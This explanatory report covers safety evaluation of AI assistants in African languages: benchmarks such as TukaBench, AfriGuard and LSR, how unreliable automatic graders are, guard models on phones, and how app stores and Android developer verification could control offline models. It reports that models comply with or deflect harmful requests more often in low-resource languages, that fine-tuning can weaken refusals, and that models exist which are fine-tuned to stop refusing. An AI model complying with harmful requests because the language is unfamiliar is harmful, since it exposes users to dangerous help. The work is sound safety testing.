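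The researchers started with JailbreakBench, an English collection of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and translated all 200 without changing their Western setting. They then rewrote the harmful requests for African settings. For example, a request about cheating in exams now named Ugandan school exams. People in Nigeria wrote another 343 harmful requests in English about matters such as local government and regional conflict, and native speakers adapted these to their own countries. A final set of 343 requests mixed English with the local language, as many people do in everyday speech, but did not cover isiXhosa. For most of the material, native speakers corrected a machine translation.

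GPT-4.1 graded each reply as refused, compliant, or deflected (neither refusing nor doing what the user asked). The averages below cover 16 models and leave out isiXhosa and the mixed-language requests.

| Reply to a harmful request | In English | In African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Complied | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell by 15 points on average, but deflections rose by almost as much. Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 13.9% of harmful requests in English and 32.6% in African languages, while Gemma-3-27B complied less often in African languages than in English.

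Akinode and colleagues argue that translated tests underestimate the danger because models do worse on requests with local content. Averaged across English and the African languages, GPT-5.2 complied with 2.6% of the directly translated requests, 10.9% of the adapted ones and 12.2% of the new ones. The rate also rose in English alone, from 1.0% to 7.0% and then 9.3%, so the content of the requests explains much of the increase. So does the way the researchers chose the new requests, because they used GPT-5.2 to discard those it easily refused. Their practical advice still holds, since a test made only of translated American requests would miss failures that local users could encounter.

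### Why deflection is not safety

An off-target answer to a dangerous request gives the user no dangerous help, but it should not count as a safety success. The model failed to help because it did not understand the request, and this protection disappears as soon as it understands better. Grok-3 deflected about half of the new harmful requests in Amharic and complied with 13.1%. The newer Grok-4.3 deflected only 27% but complied with 18.4%. An update that improves a model's Amharic could make it more dangerous in that language unless the developer also improves its refusals.

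Deflection also leaves ordinary questions unanswered. DeepSeek-3.2 deflected 11% of harmless requests in English and 47% in Amharic. A mother who asks in Amharic about her child's fever, for example, could get a fluent answer about something else.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, used human graders and found the same problem. They put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Refusal rates reached 69% in English but were as low as zero in Yoruba, mainly because the models did not understand the requests. Aya 101 understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, even though it was trained on 101 languages, including African ones. When models engaged with requests in Nigerian Pidgin, which borrows heavily from English, up to half of a given model's replies contained harmful content.

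### Why automatic graders are unreliable here

Most safety tests use one language model to grade another's replies, because human graders are slow and expensive. To check how well this works, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages grade five models' replies to the same 50 requests. GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers' majority verdict only 65.1% of the time. Agreement was 80% in Swahili, which has the most training data of these languages, and 57% in Amharic. Newer models did only slightly better. Gemini 3.5 agreed 69.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 68.2%.

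A grader has to interpret both the request and the reply, and it has much the same difficulty with Igbo or Amharic as the model it is grading. This problem is especially serious for deflection, where the grader has to detect that a plausible-looking answer does not address the request.

The errors may also affect the main result. The next table averages the five models' scores in African languages.

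| Verdict on replies to harmful requests | GPT-4.1, all requests | Native speakers, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 66% | 35% |
| Complied | 18% | 33% |
| Deflected | 16% | 32% |

The two columns cover different numbers of requests, so they aren't strictly comparable. But Akinode and colleagues meant the 50 requests to be representative. If they are, the automatic grader missed many harmful replies, and the finding that compliance barely rises in African languages may be too optimistic.

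A cruder grader can distort the results even more. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I can't", so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna also used only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunt while the others were set in stories or local customs. Refusal rates may well be lower in these languages, but this test can't establish by how much.

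### Phone-sized models do much worse

Most of the models in these tests are too large to run on a cheap phone. The smallest open-weight models in TukaBench have 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The smallest model Anyanwu and colleagues tested has 8 billion, which take up 4 GB at the same precision. Shekar and colleagues found that a phone with 8 GB of memory in practice has less than 2.5 GB available for a model and its working memory, and many poorer users have phones with much less than 8 GB.

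*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested some models close to that limit. Its benchmark covers ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and isiZulu. For each local scenario, software wrote two harmless and two harmful requests, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to alarming words alone. Native speakers checked the scenarios, translations and labels. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies out of 100 for how well they handled the risk and for language quality.

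| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cloud) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |

Moving from English to African languages lowered the cloud model's score by 2 points, Gemma 4 E4B's by 36 and Qwen3.5 4B's by 42. Tested only in English, the two small models would seem reasonably safe. Much of the loss comes from what Azime and colleagues call incidental non-assistance, in which the model fails to help with a harmful request only because its reply is broken or incomplete. An automatic grader produced these scores, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but its errors would have to be very large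 to explain gaps of this size.

This is the most worrying result for offline AI in poor regions, because the people most likely to depend on a small local model often speak the languages it handles worst. Azime and colleagues compared languages but did not compare compressed copies of the models, and compression could make the problem worse.

TukaBench, AfriGuard and LSR do not cover any South Asian language, so their figures may not apply to Bengali or Nepali. Hindi and Bengali have far more written material online than Twi or Igala, which should help. But Akinode and colleagues suspect that results for Amharic were poor partly because models break its script into many more pieces than Latin letters. Many South Asian languages also have their own scripts and could have the same problem.

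### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning a small model for a local language, the obvious remedy, can also weaken its refusals. Kaya cites research showing that a model's refusals depend heavily on the first few words of its reply and on a single direction in its internal calculations. A mechanism that narrow could be easy to disturb. Training a model on thousands of Swahili translations rewards it for good Swahili but not for continuing to refuse. Zhou and colleagues also warn that later changes to an open model can undo its safety training.

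AfriGuard reports that AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages, scored 15 points higher than Qwen3.5 4B on safety in African languages but 8 points lower in English. The two models may differ in other ways, so the adaptation may not explain all of these differences, but the results are consistent with the idea that a model can become safer in one language and less safe in another. A bilingual user who switches to English partway through a conversation would encounter both effects.

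Developers can include safety examples in fine-tuning. Azime and colleagues trained small models on harmful requests paired with proper refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers. One model, Tiny Aya Earth, became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones, rose from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100. It also gave fewer broken replies and more real refusals.

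A method that helps one model can harm another. When the researchers added explicit safety labels to the training examples, Tiny Aya Earth's replies still improved, but AfriqueQwen's got worse, even in English. The developer therefore has to test the model again after every round of fine-tuning, even when the training data is good.

### Guardrail models on a phone

A developer who doesn't trust a small model's own refusals can add a guardrail model. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) paired a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a guard of the same size. The share of replies rated safe rose from 71% to 99%, but the rater was a larger guard from the same family, which may miss the same unsafe replies as the small one. The guard doubled the memory needed and slightly more than doubled the computation.

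A guard that has to approve the whole reply also makes the user wait. On the phone that Shekar and colleagues used, a model with 0.8 billion parameters wrote 21 to 31 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, so a 100-token reply would take three to five seconds. Normally the user could read the reply as it appeared, but with the guard the screen stays blank until the model has finished and the guard has read the exchange. At the speeds measured on that phone, the guard would add about two seconds for a 50-token question and a 100-token reply.

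Alfarra and colleagues, who work for the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, propose a method that needs less memory and computation. They train a short sequence of numbers, called a soft prompt, which the app places before every request so that the model alone behaves like the model and guard combined. The soft prompt added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation, and it improved safety by about 20% on two of the models. One model's score on school mathematics fell by about 4 points. This looks like a good trade-off for a phone with little memory. But the soft prompt is trained using a guard, so if the guard doesn't work in Hausa, the prompt will probably do little to help the model refuse harmful requests in Hausa.

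A small guard model can screen requests nearly as well as a larger one, at least in English. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports average F1 scores on English requests of about 82 to 83 for a guard with 0.6 billion parameters and about 84 for an 8-billion-parameter version of the same guard.

African languages are much harder for guard models. In AfriGuard, nearly half of the guard models scored 53 or less at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. About half of the requests were harmful, so random guessing would score about 50. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark by Abdullahi and colleagues, tests whether guard models follow written safety policies in ten African languages. Anyanwu and colleagues report that one guard model's F1 score on UbuntuGuard fell from 36.9 in English to 1.4, and that models with broader training did better than models built specifically for safety. An app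 developer who assumes that a well-known guard model works in Igbo may add one that takes up the phone's memory and gives users almost no protection.

Azime and colleagues built their own guard to fix this. They took a 270-million-parameter model that could already process African languages and trained it on examples like those in AfriGuard. They report that it is competitive with guards up to 30 times larger, and they compare it directly with Google's ShieldGemma 9B. At 8 bits per parameter it would take about 0.27 GB, so many cheap phones could run it beside a small assistant.

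This is the most promising result in the section for poorer users, but the comparison makes the small guard look better than it is. ShieldGemma scored only 53 in these languages, so it was easy to match. The small guard had also trained on material produced by the same process as the test, although not on the same scenarios. The best open general-purpose model, which has 9 billion parameters and was adapted to African languages, scored 90.6.

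Other small designs need more work before they would help. Li and colleagues built a detector with only about 1 million parameters, and its search for similar known requests takes about 0.15 seconds on a Raspberry Pi. However, it relies on a separate English-language model with 300 million parameters, which a developer would have to replace for use in Yoruba or Amharic. Any of these guards might also miss a wrong dose in a polite answer to a reasonable question, because they screen for harmful content rather than mistakes.

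### A minimum test for a phone model

A developer or deployer (the organisation that puts the model into use) should at least test the exact file it will ship, in the language people will use, with native speakers grading the replies. None of the studies above meets all three conditions.

The tester should run the finished app, with its guard and any document search, on the cheapest phone that the developer claims to support. Most of the test requests can run on a server with the same model file, but somebody has to check that the phone can run the app. In an early experiment, Shekar and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an 8 GB Samsung phone, which damaged the processor and motherboard and left the phone unrecoverable. Losing a phone this way would seriously harm a family that had saved for months to buy it.

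Local speakers should write or adapt the requests, and some requests should mix languages if people talk that way. Half should be harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Three speakers should mark each reply as a refusal, compliance or deflection, and the developer should publish all three rates. Running the original model on the same requests would show whether a problem was caused by compression or fine-tuning or was already there.

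These tests would cost $680 per language at the rates Akinode and colleagues paid, which were $0.50 for each request that a native speaker translated or corrected and $0.20 for each reply graded. Preparing 400 requests would cost $200, and having three people grade every reply from both the original and the shipped model would cost $480. Grading each later version would cost $240. A small start-up could afford this for one or two languages, and a ministry or donor could pay for more.

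With 200 harmful requests, a measured compliance rate of 10% would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. That is enough to identify a generally weak model, but about four times out of five the test would miss a fault that affects one answer in a thousand. For a narrow tool, the developer can partly solve this by checking every important case instead of a sample. For example, a clinic assistant that covers 60 medicines should have all 60 doses checked in every language it offers. Such a tool also needs an accuracy test with real users, as X-ray software does, because a model that refuses every harmful request can still give bad advice.

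A safety test result applies only to the file the developer tested, so the developer should publish that file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, alongside the scores. A nurse who receives a model on a memory card could use a simple app to check whether it is the tested version or a recompressed copy.

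## Control at the app store and at installation

After testing, a cloud provider still chooses which model answers each request. With offline AI, that choice belongs to whoever controls the channel through which the model is installed on the phone, and some channels have no one controlling them.

### How a model reaches a phone

A phone's maker can install a model at the factory. Google's Gemini Nano is built into some Android phones, and the Android Developers Blog (2025) directs developers to open models for phones that lack it. The maker knows which model it ships, so a telecoms regulator that already approves handsets before sale could ask for the model's test results at the same time. This would miss phones that traders bring across the border informally.

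A model can also come with an app from a store such as Google Play. Because models are large, Google lets developers upload them separately as AI packs, which the phone downloads through Play after installation. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* limits each pack to 1.5 GB and the whole app to 4 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, 1.5 GB holds about 3 billion parameters. *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes language models meant for phones that exceeded both limits.

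A developer whose model exceeds the size limits can have the app fetch it from another server, so Google never handles the file. The limits therefore lead developers to distribute larger models with less oversight.

Users can also download a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models. Google has made this easier with AI Edge Gallery, an experimental app that runs models from Hugging Face on Android phones without a connection (Ahmed, 2025). A hosting site can delete a dangerous model or make people log in and accept terms before they download it. But it can't recall copies that people already have. If it blocks a file by its digital fingerprint, anyone can compress the model slightly differently, which changes the fingerprint, and upload it again.

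The last route is sharing in person, by Bluetooth, on a memory card or at a repair shop that loads apps for its customers. Android can check an app, which comes in a package called an APK, before installing it. It copies model weights like any other data file, without an installation check, but they do nothing until an app loads them.

| Route | Who could stop a bad model | What they would miss |
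|---|---|---|
| Installed by the phone's maker | The maker, or a regulator that approves phones for sale | Smuggled and second-hand phones |
| Inside a store app | The store | Faults that appear only in a language the store doesn't test |
| Downloaded by an app after installation | The developer, and the store if the file passes through it | A file that the developer replaces on its own server |
| Fetched from a hosting site | The site | Earlier downloads and copies on other sites |
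| Passed by Bluetooth, memory card or repair shop | Android, if the file is an app | Weights for an app that is already on the phone |

### How loan apps used their customers' phones

Regulators and Google have already tried to control harmful loan apps in poor countries. Lenders in Kenya, Nigeria and India offered small loans within minutes to people whom banks would not serve, but many of their apps first demanded access to the borrower's contacts and photos. If a payment was late, the lender could message the borrower's family, employer and friends to say that the borrower was a thief.

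The Central Bank of Kenya began to license digital lenders because of high costs, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information, according to its *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). Google had its own rules for loan apps but at first enforced them poorly where they mattered most. Android Authority cited a Bloomberg report that many of the apps breaking those rules were most common in countries such as Nigeria, India and Kenya. Google also capped the annual cost of personal loans at 36% in the United States but apparently not elsewhere.

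Google made a licence a condition of listing loan apps in India before it did so in Nigeria and Kenya. In January 2021 it removed loan apps in India at the request of the Reserve Bank of India, at least 118 of them by a consumer group's count in Quartz's *Google sets new rules for Indian personal loan apps on Play Store*. Google then gave lenders until 15 September to meet the new Indian rules. It extended the approach to Nigeria and Kenya from 31 January 2023, according to Techpoint Africa's *Google to enforce regulatory compliance for loan apps in Nigeria and Kenya*.

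Today a Kenyan lender first applies to the central bank, which reviews its business model, its consumer protection and the fitness of its owners and managers. If the bank grants a licence, it adds the lender to a public directory. The lender then declares its loan features in Google's developer console and uploads the licence. Under Google's *Financial Services* policy, Google must be able to connect the licence to the developer's account, and in Kenya it accepts only lenders in the directory.

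India goes further by listing individual apps. The Reserve Bank's 2025 rules require lenders to report every app they use and have their chief compliance officer certify each entry, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025*. Google's *Personal Loans in India* required new apps to be on the Reserve Bank's list from 30 October 2025 and gave existing apps until 28 January 2026.

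| | Kenya | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Central Bank of Kenya | Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) | Reserve Bank of India |
| Google's licence rule took effect | January 2023 | January 2023 | September 2021 |
| What Google asks for now | A licence and a place in the central bank's directory | An approval letter from the FCCPC | A licence and a place on the Reserve Bank's list of apps |
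| Scale | 281 licensed lenders by October 2026 | 457 approved lenders in January 2026 | More than 2,000 apps removed from Play in 2022 |

The Kenyan figure comes from Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026), the Nigerian one from Nairametrics' *FCCPC grants full approval to 48 more loan app companies* (2026) and the Indian one from DT Next.

Licensing a lender doesn't stop it from reading a borrower's contacts, so regulators and Google also restricted which data loan apps could access. The Reserve Bank barred loan apps from accessing contacts and media in September 2022, as Lokmat Times reported. Google banned loan apps on Play from accessing contacts and photos from 31 May 2023, according to Techpoint Africa's *Google's personal loans policy could hurt financial inclusion gains* (2023). Google's ban now also covers videos, precise location, phone numbers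 and the list of other apps on the phone.

The rule on loan app permissions was probably the best one, because it doesn't depend on the lender's honesty. An Android app has to declare its permissions in its package, so Google can check every loan app automatically. Google can't check the safety of language models this way, because no permission distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one.

### What followed

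The rules did not end the abuse. In August 2023, six months after Google's licence rule took effect in Nigeria, the FCCPC ordered Google to remove 18 more apps that either lacked approval or broke the rules. The list included apps named Swiftcash and Swiftkash, which a borrower would have had trouble telling apart, whether or not one lender owned both. In *Registration of Digital Money Lenders* (2023), the FCCPC promised further talks with Google about "how and why" unapproved apps were on Play.

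The same notice recorded that some lenders had begun sending APK files directly to customers to avoid the store. Three years later, Nairametrics reported that many lenders still operated outside Play and that harassment and defamation remained rampant despite the registration drive. It also counted 54 apps removed from Play and 112 on the FCCPC's watchlist. Most approved companies ran more than one app, for a total of over 1,000, which makes it easier for a lender that loses one app to continue under another name. Pakistan addresses this by allowing each non-bank lender only one app, and Google can close the accounts of developers who try to publish more.

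These counts of licences and removals measure how active the authorities were, not whether fewer borrowers were harmed. To measure harm, a regulator would need to publish complaints per thousand loans before and after the rules, including loans from apps outside the store. Without those figures, the fairest reading is that licensing gave borrowers a safer set of lenders to choose from and left a smaller unlicensed market that is harder to see. Ghana has a similar problem. Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana blacklists 20* reports that the country's central bank has named 20 unlicensed credit apps and warned financial institutions not to handle their transactions.

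Licensing was also slow. By October 2026 the Central Bank of Kenya had approved fewer than a third of the more than 900 applications it has received since March 2022. It attributes many of the delays to missing documents. The market still grew, and by August 2026 licensed lenders had issued 9.6 million loans worth 165.1 billion shillings, or about 17,200 shillings each.

A lawsuit can interrupt this kind of control, as happened in Nigeria. New lending rules took effect there in July 2025, with fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover. In January 2026 the FCCPC began removing lenders that had missed the compliance deadline from its register, according to Channels TV's *FCCPC Axes Defaulting Digital Lenders From Register* (2026). On 15 April a court suspended the rules after a trade association of mobile service providers sued.

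In June, Nairametrics reported that the number of approved lenders had risen to 505, but the FCCPC denied this and said it had issued no new approvals (Fabunmi, 2026, *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria's licensed loan App list*). The court upheld the rules on 20 July, and the FCCPC resumed enforcement that day (FCCPC, 2026). For three months, new lenders presumably could not get the letter Google required.

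Usim (2026), in *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending*, reports that lenders now check more carefully whether people can repay, so the rules may also make it harder for honest people with unstable incomes to borrow. The rules are partly meant to have this effect, but some of these people have nowhere else to borrow.

Loan apps were easier to control than offline models will be. Lenders have to send and collect money, so when the FCCPC struck lenders off in July 2023, it also prohibited payment companies from serving them. That measure wouldn't work against a free model, which needs no payments. A borrower shamed by a lender also knows that someone has harmed her and can usually name the app, whereas a farmer who loses a crop after bad advice may blame the weather.

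### How Android developer verification works

Nigerian lenders could leave Google Play because Android let people install app files (APKs) from almost anywhere, which is called sideloading. Google is now changing this through Android developer verification, which ties apps to named developers even outside Play. The change could affect, for example, a developer in Kampala who builds an offline farming assistant and wants to hand it out on memory cards.

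The developer first proves her identity. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the system, lists a fee, acceptance of Google's terms and a government identity document among the requirements. She then registers the app by giving its identifier and proving that she holds its private signing key. Every Android app carries a digital signature made with a private key. If someone else alters her app, the altered copy needs a new signature and no longer matches her registration.

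The third part is on the farmer's phone. In June 2026 Google began installing a new system service on most Android devices to check whether an app's developer has registered it, as Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains. If she has, the app installs normally. If she hasn't, the farmer can still install it, but only by a slower route that Google calls the advanced flow. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, describes the steps:

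1. Open the phone's developer options and allow apps from unverified developers.
2. Unlock the setting with the phone's usual security check and confirm that nobody is applying pressure.
3. Restart the phone.
4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

Google designed the delay to disrupt scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing an app immediately. The delay doesn't apply to people who install apps by cable from a computer using the Android Debug Bridge, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). It would therefore deter the farmer much more than the repair shop, which could use a laptop and a cable to load an unregistered assistant on dozens of phones in a day.

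Students and hobbyists can open a limited distribution account without a fee or a government document. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google first capped these accounts at 20 devices and has since raised the cap to 50. That would be just enough for a school with 50 tablets, like the one in Tetteh's model, but a developer would need a full account to add a second school.

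The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Transsion matters most for Africa, where its Tecno, Infinix and itel phones are common among poorer buyers. The worldwide rollout begins with the same seven stores in January 2027 and will extend to every source of apps over several months. Apps on the developer's memory cards will therefore come under the rules somewhat later than apps in Transsion's store.

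The system applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services, if they run Android 7 or newer, so only very old certified phones are exempt. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, estimates that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

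How the check works offline will matter a great deal. If the phone needs Google's servers to verify an unfamiliar app, then in a village with no connection Android must either block such apps, including legitimate ones, or install them unchecked. A ministry that plans to distribute an assistant on memory cards should test installation on real phones without a connection before it produces the cards.

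### Safety against openness

In March 2026, Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, reported that the company had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Play. That is Google's own figure about its own store, and it measures malicious software, not whether an assistant gives sound advice. But the argument for verifying developers' identities is good. An anonymous developer whose harmful app is removed can return under another name the next day, and verification makes that harder.

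Verification could close part of the gap that Nigerian lenders found. A lender that sends APK files to customers would have to register them or lose most of its ordinary users to the 24-hour wait, and the FCCPC could ask Google who registered a given app. Mobile money providers see a lot of identity fraud despite their own checks, so some lenders would register under borrowed or stolen identities, but verification would still be a real improvement on having no name at all.

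F-Droid objects that its catalogue depends on volunteers whom it can't force to register, and that it can't register their apps itself without taking over the apps' identities. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project expects the rule to end it in its present form, and notes that malicious apps have repeatedly turned up on Play itself and that Android already includes a tool that can detect and remove them. The developers of NewPipe, a popular open-source app for watching YouTube, refuse to register and are telling users how to get round the restrictions (Mehta, 2026, *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*).

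Privacy is a more serious concern for some developers who might build offline AI. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) argues that collecting legal names could put developers in danger. Someone who makes an offline health assistant for gay men in Uganda, where gay sex is a serious crime, has good reason not to give a legal name to a company that could receive a court order for it. The limited account would not require an identity document, but the app could be installed on only 50 phones.

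Critics also object to the power this gives one company. Google can now make almost any app hard to install on a certified phone, wherever the app comes from. However, *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026) reports that Google has begun distributing rival app stores through Play. Those stores will still depend on Google to verify the developers whose apps they carry. A government that used this system for AI safety would depend on a foreign company to apply its rules, as the FCCPC did when it had to ask Google why unapproved lenders were still on Play.

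Some of the criticism goes too far. Keep Android Open tells owners that the change "irrevocably blocks" their right to run the software they choose, which isn't true while the advanced flow exists. In an Android Authority poll that Keverenge cites, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it makes Android less open, but the site's readers are enthusiasts, who aren't the usual victims of phone scams.

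Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. That suggests little disruption for most people, but the figure mostly reflects popular apps. An assistant in a language with 200,000 speakers could disappear without changing it noticeably. On balance, the system seems worth having as long as Google keeps the slower route open and makes full registration cheap for small developers in poor countries.

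### A verified developer and an untested model

Verification identifies the developer but doesn't test the AI model. The developer in Kampala could complete every step and still distribute an assistant that recommends twice the safe dose of a pesticide. If somebody noticed the error, registration would help a regulator find her.

Even if a store tests the assistant thoroughly, users may later get a different model. Suppose the app downloads its weights from the developer's server when a farmer first opens it. The store tests the app in March and finds it safe. In April the developer puts a new weights file on the server, perhaps because it handles Luganda better, and every later user gets a model that nobody at the store has seen. The app's code, signature and registration all stay the same. Google would handle the new file only if the developer sent it through Play as an AI pack.

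Apps that can run any model are even harder to control, because users can load a model from a website or memory card, including one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer has done nothing wrong and may not know that the model exists. Google could ban these apps from Play, but it publishes one itself. A ban would also take a useful tool from researchers and small firms, and the apps would still be available as APK files.

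### What stores now ask of AI apps

Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy already requires apps that generate text, images or video to prevent restricted content, such as material that facilitates child abuse. The policy covers chatbots if conversation is a central feature of the app. Google's guidance makes developers responsible for what their apps generate, and the company can reject or remove apps that break these rules. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), apps must also give users a way to report offensive content. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, August 2026) drew developers' attention to sexual images made of people without their consent.

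These rules apply to both offline and cloud apps on Play, but they focus on offensive and deceptive content, so, like guardrail models, they could miss a wrong dose. The reporting button is also less useful offline, because the phone can't send a complaint until it has a signal.

A user can't easily find out which model an app contains. Google doesn't expressly require developers to disclose AI use in an app's description, though leaving out a key AI feature could count as misleading, according to the law firm Revera's *AI in Mobile Applications*. Google has told developers to test their models thoroughly. According to thenote.app's summary of its 2024 announcement, Google may ask for records of that testing in future, which is weaker than requiring them before an app is listed.

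### Could a store require a test record?

Such a requirement might work like the loan rules. Lenders already use a Google declaration form to describe their loan features and upload a licence. Developers of AI apps could provide the following on a similar form.

| What the developer declares | How the store could check it |
|---|---|
| The base model, its version and any fine-tuning or compression | Compare the files with published versions, which works poorly for a heavily modified model |
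| The fingerprint of each model file | Recalculate it from the file |
| The app's purpose and languages | Compare them with the app's description and menus |
| A test record for each language | Rerun a sample of the questions on a server |
| Where the app gets any later model | Watch which servers the app contacts during review |

The store could also require the app to check each downloaded file against the declared fingerprint and load only those that match. A dishonest developer could leave this check out of a later version or write it badly. But most developers who ship an untested model are probably careless rather than dishonest, and a form that requires a test record would at least oblige them to have one.

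Deciding which apps should pass is the hardest part. When Google checks a lender's licence in Kenya, it relies on a judgement that the central bank has already made. No African or South Asian regulator keeps a comparable public list of approved language models, and Google is poorly placed to decide whether Hausa-language advice about goats is good enough. A health ministry could keep such a list for a few medical apps. Google planned something similar in Europe, where certified apps would carry a "Medical Device" label from January 2026, according to its *Policy Deadlines* page.

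For most other apps, disclosing test details without setting a pass mark seems more realistic. Play could show the model's name, the languages it was tested in and the date of the test. A charity choosing between two assistants could then see that one offers Igbo but has test results only in English. Few farmers would read the label, so it would mainly help organisations that install apps on other people's phones.

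A heavy testing requirement could also drive developers away from app stores. At the rates in the TukaBench study, a basic test would cost about $680 per language, so a start-up with ten languages would pay $6,800 before earning anything. It might distribute APK files instead, as the Nigerian lenders did, and users would lose the checks that Play already makes. Stores should therefore match the requirement to the risk and ask for a full test record only from apps that offer medical, legal or financial advice. Apps that let users load any model can't declare one in advance, but stores could require them to warn users who load a file with no test record.

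Android's permissions could help with one narrow problem, which is that an app's model can change after the store has reviewed it. An app that doesn't declare the internet permission can't open a network connection itself. If such an app includes its model in its package and has no function for importing others, the model can change only when the whole app is updated, and the store can review each new version. Google Play could label these apps as having a fixed model. The drawback for developers is that such an app couldn't send back reports of wrong answers or download a corrected model on its own.

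## Updates, expiry and recall on phones that are rarely online

An app whose model can't change on its own is easier to review, but its mistakes remain until someone updates it. Most offline assistants will eventually need correcting, for example when a ministry changes its recommended malaria treatment or a nurse notices a wrong dose. The size of the update matters a lot when a phone has an hour of signal a week and its owner pays for every megabyte.

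### What may need changing

Developers can update several parts of an assistant separately. The weights are the model itself. An adapter is a small set of parameters that the app applies on top of the weights, for example to improve the model's Luganda. Some assistants also search reference documents, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call a set of documents and its search index a "knowledge pack". Safety rules are instructions that the app adds to each request, plus any lists of blocked topics. The app and the phone's operating system need updates too.

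| Part | Typical size | Can a person review the change? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 GB to several GB | No; only testing shows what changed | Go back to the old version |
| Adapter | About 20 MB for 10 million parameters at 16 bits | No | Remove the adapter |
| Reference documents | About 5 MB for 950 short passages | The text, yes; the search index, no | Remove the pack |
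| Safety rules | Up to a few hundred KB | Yes | Restore the old rules |
| App, without its model | Tens of MB | Yes, with the source code | Install an earlier version |
| Operating system | 537 MB for one security patch | Only in part | Rarely possible for the owner |

The operating system figure is for a Tecno Spark 40 Pro+ and comes from the unofficial TRANSSION Updates Tracker. The adapter and document sizes are estimates. In the document pack, the index is several times larger than the text because the search software stores about 4 KB of numbers for each passage.

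If a health or farm assistant looks up facts in documents, its developer can correct a wrong dose by sending out a small file, which a pharmacist can read first. This is a strong reason to build such assistants around document search, but the model can still give a wrong answer when the document is right. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis' tests, the search put the right passage among the top three results for 98% of answerable questions, while the 3-billion-parameter model answered only 75% correctly. Similarly, a rule that forbids advice on mixing pesticides is easy to read, but developers have to test the model to find out whether it obeys the rule.

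### What an update costs in Malawi

Mobile data in Malawi cost an average of $0.77 per gigabyte in July 2026, according to Broadband Genie's *Global Mobile Data Price League 2026*. A 2 GB update, which is the size of a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, would therefore cost $1.54. National income in Malawi is roughly $50 per person per month, so the share of an average month's income is:

2 × $0.77 ÷ $50 = 3.1%

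Twelve such updates a year would cost $18.48, more than a third of a month's income. A 300 KB update to the safety rules would cost about a fortieth of a US cent.

A 2 GB model update could use up a person's entire monthly data allowance. *Measuring digital development* (2024), by the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, defines an entry-level mobile broadband basket as at least 2 GB a month. By ITU's figures, that basket cost 4.6% of average income in the least developed countries in 2024 and 0.3% in Europe. For a larger basket, ITU (2025) found that the burden on the poorest 40% of people in the poorest countries is about twice the national average.

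Average prices can mislead, because people who buy data in small bundles often pay far more per gigabyte. The price league gives $0.62 per gigabyte for the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Research ICT Africa's *RAMP index insights* (2026) found that the cheapest 1 GB monthly bundle there cost $10 in late 2025. Two of these bundles would cost roughly a third of the average monthly income. For Rwanda, the price league's figure is the higher one, at $5.52 compared with no more than $1.54 in Research ICT Africa's data. A developer should check what its own users pay before deciding how often to send them a new model.

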